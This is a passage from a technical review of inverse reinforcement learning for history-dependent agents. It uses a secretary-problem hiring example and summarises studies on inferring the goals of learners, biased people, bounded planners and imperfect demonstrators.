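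Choi and Kim inferred rewards for agents with memory in 2011, and Topper and colleagues inferred history-dependent rewards in 2024, so Ke and colleagues seem to overstate when they describe SWIRL as the first IRL model with history-dependent policies and rewards. SWIRL's advance is to use both modes and windows on long, untidy records of animal behavior. But those records contain 119,000 points, far more than a six-step trajectory or 91 hiring decisions.

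### Detecting that a state is too small

An observer can test for missing history before paying for a larger state. If a policy is Markov on the present states, the probability of an action should be the same after every history that leads to a given state:

P(a | s, h) = P(a | s).

The observer can collect all the decisions made in one state, group them by what happened earlier, and compare how often each action occurs in each group.

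A couple of dozen searches are enough to detect history dependence in an employer who takes the third candidate. This employer accepts in position 3 only if the applicant in position 2 was also a candidate. On average, 24 searches include eight with a candidate in position 3, and in four of those the applicant in position 2 was a candidate too. The employer would accept in those four and reject in the other four. If history made no difference, four acceptances among those eight searches would match this pattern only once in 70 times.

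Inferring rules with longer memories takes more data, because the relevant histories are rarer. The observer would have to combine evidence from many positions, for example by testing whether the run of non-candidates helps to predict acceptance once position is known. This test can detect only the kinds of history dependence it includes, and a six-step record cannot reveal dependence on anything that happened ten steps earlier.

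Evidence that choices depend on history can be misleading when the data come from many people. Suppose half of a group of employers reject the first three applicants and half reject the first ten, and each then takes the next candidate. In a search with candidates in positions 1, 3 and 6, both kinds of employer reach position 6, and half of them accept there. If there is also a candidate in position 5, the first kind has already hired, so everyone still searching rejects the candidate in position 6. In the combined data, the same state leads to different choices after different histories, even though every employer follows a Markov policy. Short observations of many people make this mistake easy, and only repeated observations of the same person can rule it out.

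Another approach is to fit models with different amounts of history and see which best predicts held-out data, as Ke and colleagues did. For the maze, the longest window they tried, four, predicted best, so the right length may be longer. However, a longer window can predict worse either because the added history does not matter or because there are too few data to estimate its effect, and this comparison does not separate the two.

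In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent is an expert who acts almost optimally, and ask how much information must be missing from the record to explain its apparent mistakes. In their example, doctors give a drug only to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of all patients. If the record omits blood pressure, someone using ordinary IRL might conclude that the other treatment is better and that doctors are wrong 25% of the time.

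Their method first fits a single reward function to everybody, using only the recorded information. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory its own adjustment, which raises or lowers the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small. The average size of the adjustments measures how much is missing from the record, and their locations show where in the state space the record is inadequate.

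In simulated navigation tasks, the recorded position did not show which way the agent intended to turn at a junction. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden choice governed the route, 1.1 when the same hidden choice governed two junctions, and 2.7 when each junction had its own hidden choice. The adjustment increased with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of junctions.

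Benac and colleagues also used intensive-care records of doctors' treatment choices for low blood pressure. The average adjustment was 5.63 when the state included all the recorded variables and 13.66 when it included only the time. Adding poor predictors of treatment to the time-only state hardly changed the average. With all the variables, the adjustments raised the share of correctly matched actions from 63% to 89%.

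Each patient's adjustment has 120 coefficients fitted to that patient's own treatments, so that increase does not show that the method could predict 89% of decisions for new patients. Benac and colleagues compare the result with earlier methods that matched 50 to 60% of actions, but those methods lacked this advantage unless they were also fitted to each patient separately.

The method also cannot separate missing information from bad decisions, because it assumes that bad decisions are rare. This is a reasonable starting assumption for doctors but a poor one for employers who take the fifth candidate. If the method were applied to such an employer in the small model, it would produce large adjustments, indicating that a lot of information was missing. The observer would know to look for a better state, but not whether the employer was remembering something, seeing something unrecorded or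 making mistakes.

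## Modelling the decision process instead of enlarging the state

When an observer adds history to the state, the reward can depend on history too, and the observer may infer that the employer is rewarded for hiring the fifth candidate. The alternative is to define the reward on the small state and model separately how the employer uses a goal and a history to make a choice. In that model, the employer wants the best applicant, and the count of candidates is part of the employer's decision rule. This approach needs few extra states but many more assumptions about people.

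### Summing over rules

Let g stand for a rule together with its setting, such as "reject the first 29", and let hₜ be everything the employer has seen up to decision t. The likelihood of a record D under a reward R is

P(D | R) = Σ_g P(g | R) × P(a₁ | h₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | hₙ, g)

Each choice may depend on the whole history, but R is still a function of the small state. P(g | R) is the probability that someone with goal R would use rule g. For now, we assume this probability is the same for every goal. Each of the three rules has a prior probability of one third, and all settings within a range are equally likely.

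Suppose an employer with 80 applicants meets candidates in positions 1, 2, 6, 9 and 31, and hires the last of these. The runs of non-candidates just before them are 0, 0, 3, 2 and 21 long. A rule without noise gives these choices a probability of either 1 or 0, so the likelihood of each kind of rule is the share of its settings that fit. (The figures for employers in this section are original calculations.)

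| Rule | Settings considered | Settings that fit | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1 to 40 | 9 to 30 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Successive non-candidate | 1 to 40 | 4 to 21 | 0.45 | 41% |
| Candidate count | 1 to 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 9% |

All three rules can explain the search perfectly. The candidate count rule falls behind because only one of its ten settings does so.

In a second search, the same employer meets candidates in positions 1, 3 and 20 and hires the third of them. That rules out every candidate-count rule, since the employer hired the fifth candidate in the first search. In a third search, the candidates are in positions 1, 4, 15, 26 and 45, and the employer hires the one in position 45. No cutoff explains both hiring the candidate in position 20 and rejecting the one in position 26. Only the successive non-candidate rule is left, with k between 11 and 16.

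People make mistakes, so an observer would normally allow for some. If the employer departs from the rule in 5% of decisions, each decision that doesn't fit an explanation makes that explanation 19 times less probable. The posterior after three searches is then 88% for the successive non-candidate rule, 8% for a cutoff and 3% for a candidate count.

A record that stops early is much less useful. If the observer of the first search had left after position 9, having seen only rejections, the posterior would have been 34% for a cutoff, 40% for the successive non-candidate rule, and 26% for a candidate count. An observer who arrived late would also have to sum over the candidates who might have appeared earlier.

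The calculation covers 90 combinations of rule and setting and involves no planning, whereas a state space that can express all three rules has 82,240 states. But the calculation works only if the employer's rule is on the list. An employer who switched between rules would look like someone who made many slips, and Qiao and Beling note that people's choices tend to look like mixtures.

### From the rule to the goal

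So far the observer has learned nothing about the goal. If P(g | R) is the same for every R, the likelihood doesn't depend on R either, so the posterior over goals equals the prior however many searches the observer sees. To learn about the goal, the observer has to assume something about how people choose rules for their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot get this kind of assumption from behaviour alone.

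Suppose an employer rejects the first 8 of 80 applicants, then hires the next one who is better than all the earlier ones. If scores are spread evenly, 8 is the best cutoff for an employer who wants a high score, but the best cutoff is 29 for one who cares only about hiring the best applicant.

An observer who assumes people choose the best setting for their goal would conclude that this employer wants a high score. One who assumes people usually stop about 20 applicants too soon would conclude that the employer wants only the best applicant. The employer's choices fit both explanations equally well.

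Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. Participants in secretary experiments often stopped early even when the instructions counted only hiring the best applicant as success. An observer who assumed they had chosen the best cutoff would have inferred that many of them had a goal they had been told not to pursue.

The methods below differ in how they link the agent's goal to its decision rule. Most derive the agent's behaviour from the goal using a fixed procedure, such as learning or limited planning, so different goals lead to different choices.

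### Agents who are still learning

A person who is learning what they like uses history by necessity, since their next choice depends on how the earlier ones turned out. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a learner by a set of internal estimates, a function that turns the estimates into a policy, and a function that updates them after each trajectory. The observer does not see the estimates, but can reconstruct them for any candidate reward:

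1. Start from the learner's initial estimates.
2. Calculate how probable the next recorded trajectory is, given the current estimates.
3. Fill in the rewards that the learner would have received under the candidate reward.
4. Update the estimates and go on to the next trajectory.

In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana. The person has tried neither action before the first choice, so evidence about which fruit they like starts with the second. Suppose the fruit they like is worth 1 and the other −1, they take the value of the fruit they got as their new estimate for that action, and β is 2. After getting an apple, someone who likes apples repeats the action with probability 0.88, and someone who prefers bananas repeats it with probability 0.12.

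This works even if both actions produce either fruit with equal probability. A Boltzmann-rational person who knew that would choose at random and reveal no preference. The learner doesn't know it yet, so their reactions to chance outcomes reveal a preference.

Giles and Chan also built an environment with four rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so a Boltzmann-rational agent behaved the same way under all of them. Five hundred trajectories from that agent left the four rewards equally probable, but with 500 from a learner with β = 5, the probability of the true reward approached 1. So observing an agent that is still learning can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, which no amount of data from an agent that has finished learning can do.

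Their test of wrong assumptions used a 5 by 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. When the observer assumed that a learner had a fixed policy, the true reward's probability was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. The early trajectories misled this observer most, because the learner's policy was then furthest from the one the observer expected. Wrong assumptions about the details of the learning did less harm. The parameter λ sets how much the learner relies on the rewards it received instead of its own estimates of future rewards. When the true value of λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

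*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied much shorter records. A person repeatedly chooses one of four levers, each of which pays 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise pays nothing. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. The person might, for example, follow win-stay-lose-shift, a rule that repeats the last choice if it paid and otherwise switches to another lever at random. The game has only one state, so a Markov policy can only choose each lever with a fixed probability and cannot express this rule.

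An observer who knows the rule can deduce the payoffs from the choices. If the person chooses lever A twice and then lever B, the first choice of A paid and the second did not. Five choices therefore reveal four payoffs.

Chan and colleagues measured the probability density the observer gave to the true payoff chances after five choices. The table shows their results, converted from logarithms, as multiples of the prior density, so a figure below 1 means the observer would have done better to ignore the data. In the last column, the observer assumes the person already knows the best lever and nearly always picks it.

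| How the person chooses | Observer knows the rule | Observer assumes near-optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Gittins index, the optimal rule for a discounted game | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Best lever so far, with occasional random choices | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Upper credible limit, which favours promising but uncertain levers | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Thompson sampling, which picks levers by their chance of being best | 1.0 | 0.8 |

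Knowing the right rule always helped, but for the last two rules it only prevented a mistake, because those rules are so random that five choices reveal almost nothing about the payoffs.

The researchers then trained a robot to help. The person asked for a lever, the robot decided which one to pull, and the person saw the result. Over 50 rounds, a robot that knew the person was using win-stay-lose-shift raised the total payoff by 3.75. A robot that assumed the person chose near-optimally lowered it by 1.97. Assuming the wrong kind of learning gave results between a gain of 0.94 and a loss of 2.21, so knowing only that the person is learning is not enough.

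Win-stay-lose-shift performs poorly on its own because it never settles on the best lever. But its choices communicate the payoffs so well that a robot that knows the rule can in theory match the best possible player who sees the payoffs.

Inferring the reward of a more complicated learner takes far more data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent improves its policy in small steps, each proportional to the reward it has just received. The observer divides the trajectories into consecutive groups of 15, estimates a policy for each group, and looks for the reward that explains the changes from one group to the next. The observer has to know the agent's learning rate.

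An experiment on a grid of 49 squares used 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps each. A policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, about the same as the 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The outline of the reward began to appear with the first 750 trajectories, or 11,250 steps. The learners in all three studies were simulated, and people may well learn in less regular ways.

### Biased and mistaken agents

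Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's method infers a person's preferences together with their beliefs, their type of discounting and the amount of noise in their choices. The past can also affect behaviour through beliefs. Two people in the same street may act differently because one has already walked past the noodle shop and seen that it is closed.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes three short walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at a vegetarian café. On the café walk, the person takes a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop. A model with fixed preferences implies that the person prefers doughnuts and that the café trip is noise. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, because the detour suggests that the person is avoiding temptation.

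They compared this with the judgement of 50 people who saw the same three walks. Of these, 27 (54%) chose the café, a result that coin tosses could easily produce. This is evidence that people don't simply count choices, but only weak evidence that they favour the café. Human judgement was also the only standard available, since the person on the map had no true preferences to recover.

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* describes temptation as a conflict between two reward functions. A fast, automatic system has a reward of 1 for a doughnut and 0 for a kale smoothie, while a slower, deliberate system has rewards of −1 and 1. The deliberate system makes the choices but incurs a penalty for overruling the automatic one.

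In simulations, ordinary IRL inferred that such a person likes doughnuts, because they eat a doughnut whenever they start near one. A correct two-system model attributed the liking to the automatic system alone. When the two-system model was wrong only about whether the automatic system foresees being overruled, it recovered the right order of preferences for one direction of error but not the other. Even the correct model can guide a helper only if the helper assumes that the deliberate system's reward is what the person really wants.

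People can also be wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person acts almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. The observer first watches the person do tasks with known goals and works out what they believe about the effects of their actions. The observer then uses those beliefs to infer unknown goals.

The first stage needs several tasks, because with a single known goal the observer could explain any behaviour by assuming the agent believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Far fewer beliefs can explain behaviour under many different goals. In a simulated grid world, the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

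Reddy and colleagues also tested the first stage on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and a slower version of the game's physics best explained their actions. An assistant then used this model to infer where the player meant each action to take the craft, and chose the action that would take it there under the game's actual physics.

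With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the players' goal was known throughout, and the tests that inferred an unknown reward used only simulated people.

### Planners with limited computation

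People rarely plan a whole task before they start; they work out a few steps, carry them out and think again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this decision process. The agent searches for a plan until it has used up a random budget, then follows the best partial plan it has found. It plans again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

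The stored plan makes the agent's behaviour depend on history. Two agents with the same goal can stand in the same place and move in different directions because they made their plans at different points. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a plan, and gives more weight to those that predict the observed steps. It does more planning for a hypothesis only when the observed steps go beyond the current plan, which saves a lot of computation.

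One test used a maze in which the agent needed keys to reach one of three gems. In one case, the agent walked towards a gem, discovered that it needed another key and turned back. Bayesian IRL continued to favour the wrong gem, because under Boltzmann noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps. Across ten trajectories, the planning model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

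The next table gives results after a quarter, half and three quarters of each trajectory. "Probability" is the average posterior probability of the true goal, and "ranked first" is how often the true goal was the most probable one.

| Task | Measure | Planning model | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and gems, 3 goals | Probability | 0.37, 0.51, 0.61 | 0.37, 0.36, 0.42 |
| | Ranked first | 74%, 74%, 74% | 44%, 60%, 80% |
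| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | Probability | 0.47, 0.83, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.29, 0.45 |
| | Ranked first | 78%, 84%, 91% | 73%, 80%, 96% |
| Attacks on servers, 20 goals | Probability | 0.56, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.53 |
| | Ranked first | 65%, 87%, 87% | 94%, 100%, 100% |

The planning model was usually much more confident in the true goal, although the two methods started out equally confident in the maze. It was not consistently better at identifying the true goal, and on the server task it was worse throughout. Some of the difference in confidence may come from the amount of noise the researchers assumed for Bayesian IRL. The comparison also favoured Bayesian IRL, which was given the states the agent would visit in advance, information an observer working in real time could not have. Without that advantage, Bayesian IRL did not get beyond equal odds in the maze.

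Many of the test trajectories came from the same planning model that the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested the method on trajectories from five people, who produced 30 each. Given three quarters of a trajectory, the method ranked the person's true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. The sample is small, but this is one of the few direct tests of whether such a method can recover a real person's goal.

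Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model an agent that runs a step-by-step computation to find good actions and stops after a hidden number of steps. The observer infers that number together with the agent's goal. The method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what people meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games.

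The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill, so they seem to measure something real. But the players' goal in chess is already known, so a model can predict moves better by estimating skill more accurately, without getting better at inferring what people want.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a more general scheme. It splits an agent into a recognition policy, which updates an internal state with each new observation, and a decision policy, which chooses an action from that internal state. For the employer who hires the fifth candidate, the recognition policy adds one to a count whenever a candidate appears, and the decision policy accepts when the count reaches five. Because the count is held in the internal state, the reward can still be defined on the small state.

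The main example is an agent that seeks reward but incurs penalties for complexity. It is penalised for departing from a default way of acting, from default beliefs about the world, or from a default way of updating those beliefs. The sizes of these three penalties describe how flexible, optimistic or easily surprised the agent is.

Jarrett and colleagues accept that an observer cannot infer all of this at once. The observer has to fix some parameters in advance and infer the rest relative to them. With the employer, an observer could fix the goal as hiring the best applicant and measure how the employer's decisions depart from the ideal, or fix the decision process and infer the goal. The framework makes this choice explicit but does not determine which part to fix.

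### Bounds on how much the agent loses

All of these methods require a description of how the agent decides. A more recent group requires only a limit on how much value the agent loses. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start with one optimal expert and add others known to fall short of it by at most a certain amount. They then look for the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with what is known about the experts.

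Suppose the optimal expert takes action A and a weaker expert takes action B, after which both behave the same way. The optimal expert's choice implies that A is worth at least as much as B. If the weaker expert loses at most 0.2, A is worth at most 0.2 more than B. Observing only the optimal expert could not provide this upper limit. The weaker expert adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if the bound on its loss is so loose that any behaviour would satisfy it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a bound of 20 is that loose.

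Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for an optimal expert. For each demonstrator they keep the rewards r that satisfy

max over d′ of (r · d′) − r · d ≤ ε

where d is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, d′ is any occupancy measure possible in that environment, and ε is the most that the demonstrator could be losing. The feasible set contains the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator.

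Such a bound can apply to a rule with memory even though Kim and colleagues define their demonstrators by Markov policies. A rule's expected value depends only on its occupancy measure, and every history-dependent rule shares its occupancy measure with some Markov policy. The observer can therefore apply the test without knowing that an employer is counting candidates.

The next table shows the test applied to three employers with 80 applicants. It compares the true goal, hiring the best applicant, with the opposite goal of hiring anyone else. The best rule for the true goal succeeds 37.2% of the time. An employer can achieve the opposite goal 98.8% of the time by accepting the first applicant.

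| Employer's rule | Loss if the goal is the best applicant | Loss if the goal is anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Successive non-candidate, k = 15 | 2.0 points | 34.0 points |
| Accept the fifth candidate | 15.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Accept the third candidate | 22.9 points | 13.1 points |

For the first employer, any bound between 2 and 34 points keeps the true goal and excludes the opposite one. For the second, the bound must fall within a five-point range. For the third, no bound works. This employer is better at avoiding the best applicant than at finding them, so any bound that admits the true goal also admits its opposite.

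A second demonstrator can help. If the observer knows that the first and third employers share a goal, the bound on the first excludes the opposite goal for both. Kim and colleagues used this in a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The value that the truly optimal behaviour would lose under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method, which tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

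The feasible set always contains some useless rewards, including every constant reward. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform some poor baseline policy. This is sensible if the demonstrators are at least trying to do well, but it reintroduces an assumption about behaviour.

Short records are as serious a problem here as for the projection method, because the observer has to estimate how often the agent visits each state over the whole task. Almost any gain or loss could occur after the record ends. The grid experiment used 100 trajectories of 40 steps for each demonstrator.

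### Language models

Language-model agents would be a natural test for methods that allow for history, because they choose each action based on everything in their context, including their own earlier actions. An observer who recorded only the current state of the task would miss that history, much as one who records only the position of the current candidate does.

Kim and colleagues used a language model in their experiments to learn a reward, not as an agent with unknown goals. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on demonstrations of arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. They then checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a small error.

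It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, for an average of 70%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from a constant reward. The result suggests that loss bounds can work outside small grids. However, the researchers designed the demonstrators' errors to follow a simple pattern, and the result does not show whether anyone could infer a language-model agent's goals from a few of its actions.

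### What the observer has to know

The methods differ most in what they require before the observer sees any data. The last column gives the shortest record for which each method has produced a useful result, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

| Approach | Needed beforehand | Shortest useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over listed rules | The possible rules, and how people choose them for their goals | Three complete searches to identify the rule, none to identify the goal |
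| Learning | The learning procedure and its starting point | Five choices, for win-stay-lose-shift |
| Bias or false belief | The possible biases, or tasks with known goals | Three short walks, with an uncertain answer |
| Limited planning | The possible goals and the method of search | A quarter of a trajectory |
| Bound on loss | The largest possible loss, and how often the agent visits each state | 4,000 steps from one demonstrator, with a large remaining error |

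The method tends to need less data when the observer can specify the decision process more precisely. Five choices are enough to learn something about a person who follows win-stay-lose-shift, because whether they repeat or change a choice shows whether the last payoff was a win or a loss. A loss bound assumes much less about the agent, so the observer learns much less from each step.

Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals, which suggests a way to estimate the missing relationship between goals and rules. In the secretary problem, experimenters could pay some participants only for hiring the best applicant and others according to the score of the person they hire, then record which rules and settings each group uses. Those frequencies would be estimates of P(g | R), which an observer could then apply to an employer whose goal is unknown.

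The estimates might not apply to real hiring. Goldstein and colleagues found that players changed how they decided within a few games, and that a single lucky win affected the next decision, so the observer would need participants with about the same experience and information as the employer. Payment also doesn't remove every other motive. If participants stopped early to save time, P(g | R) would look like a bias even though part of it was a preference.
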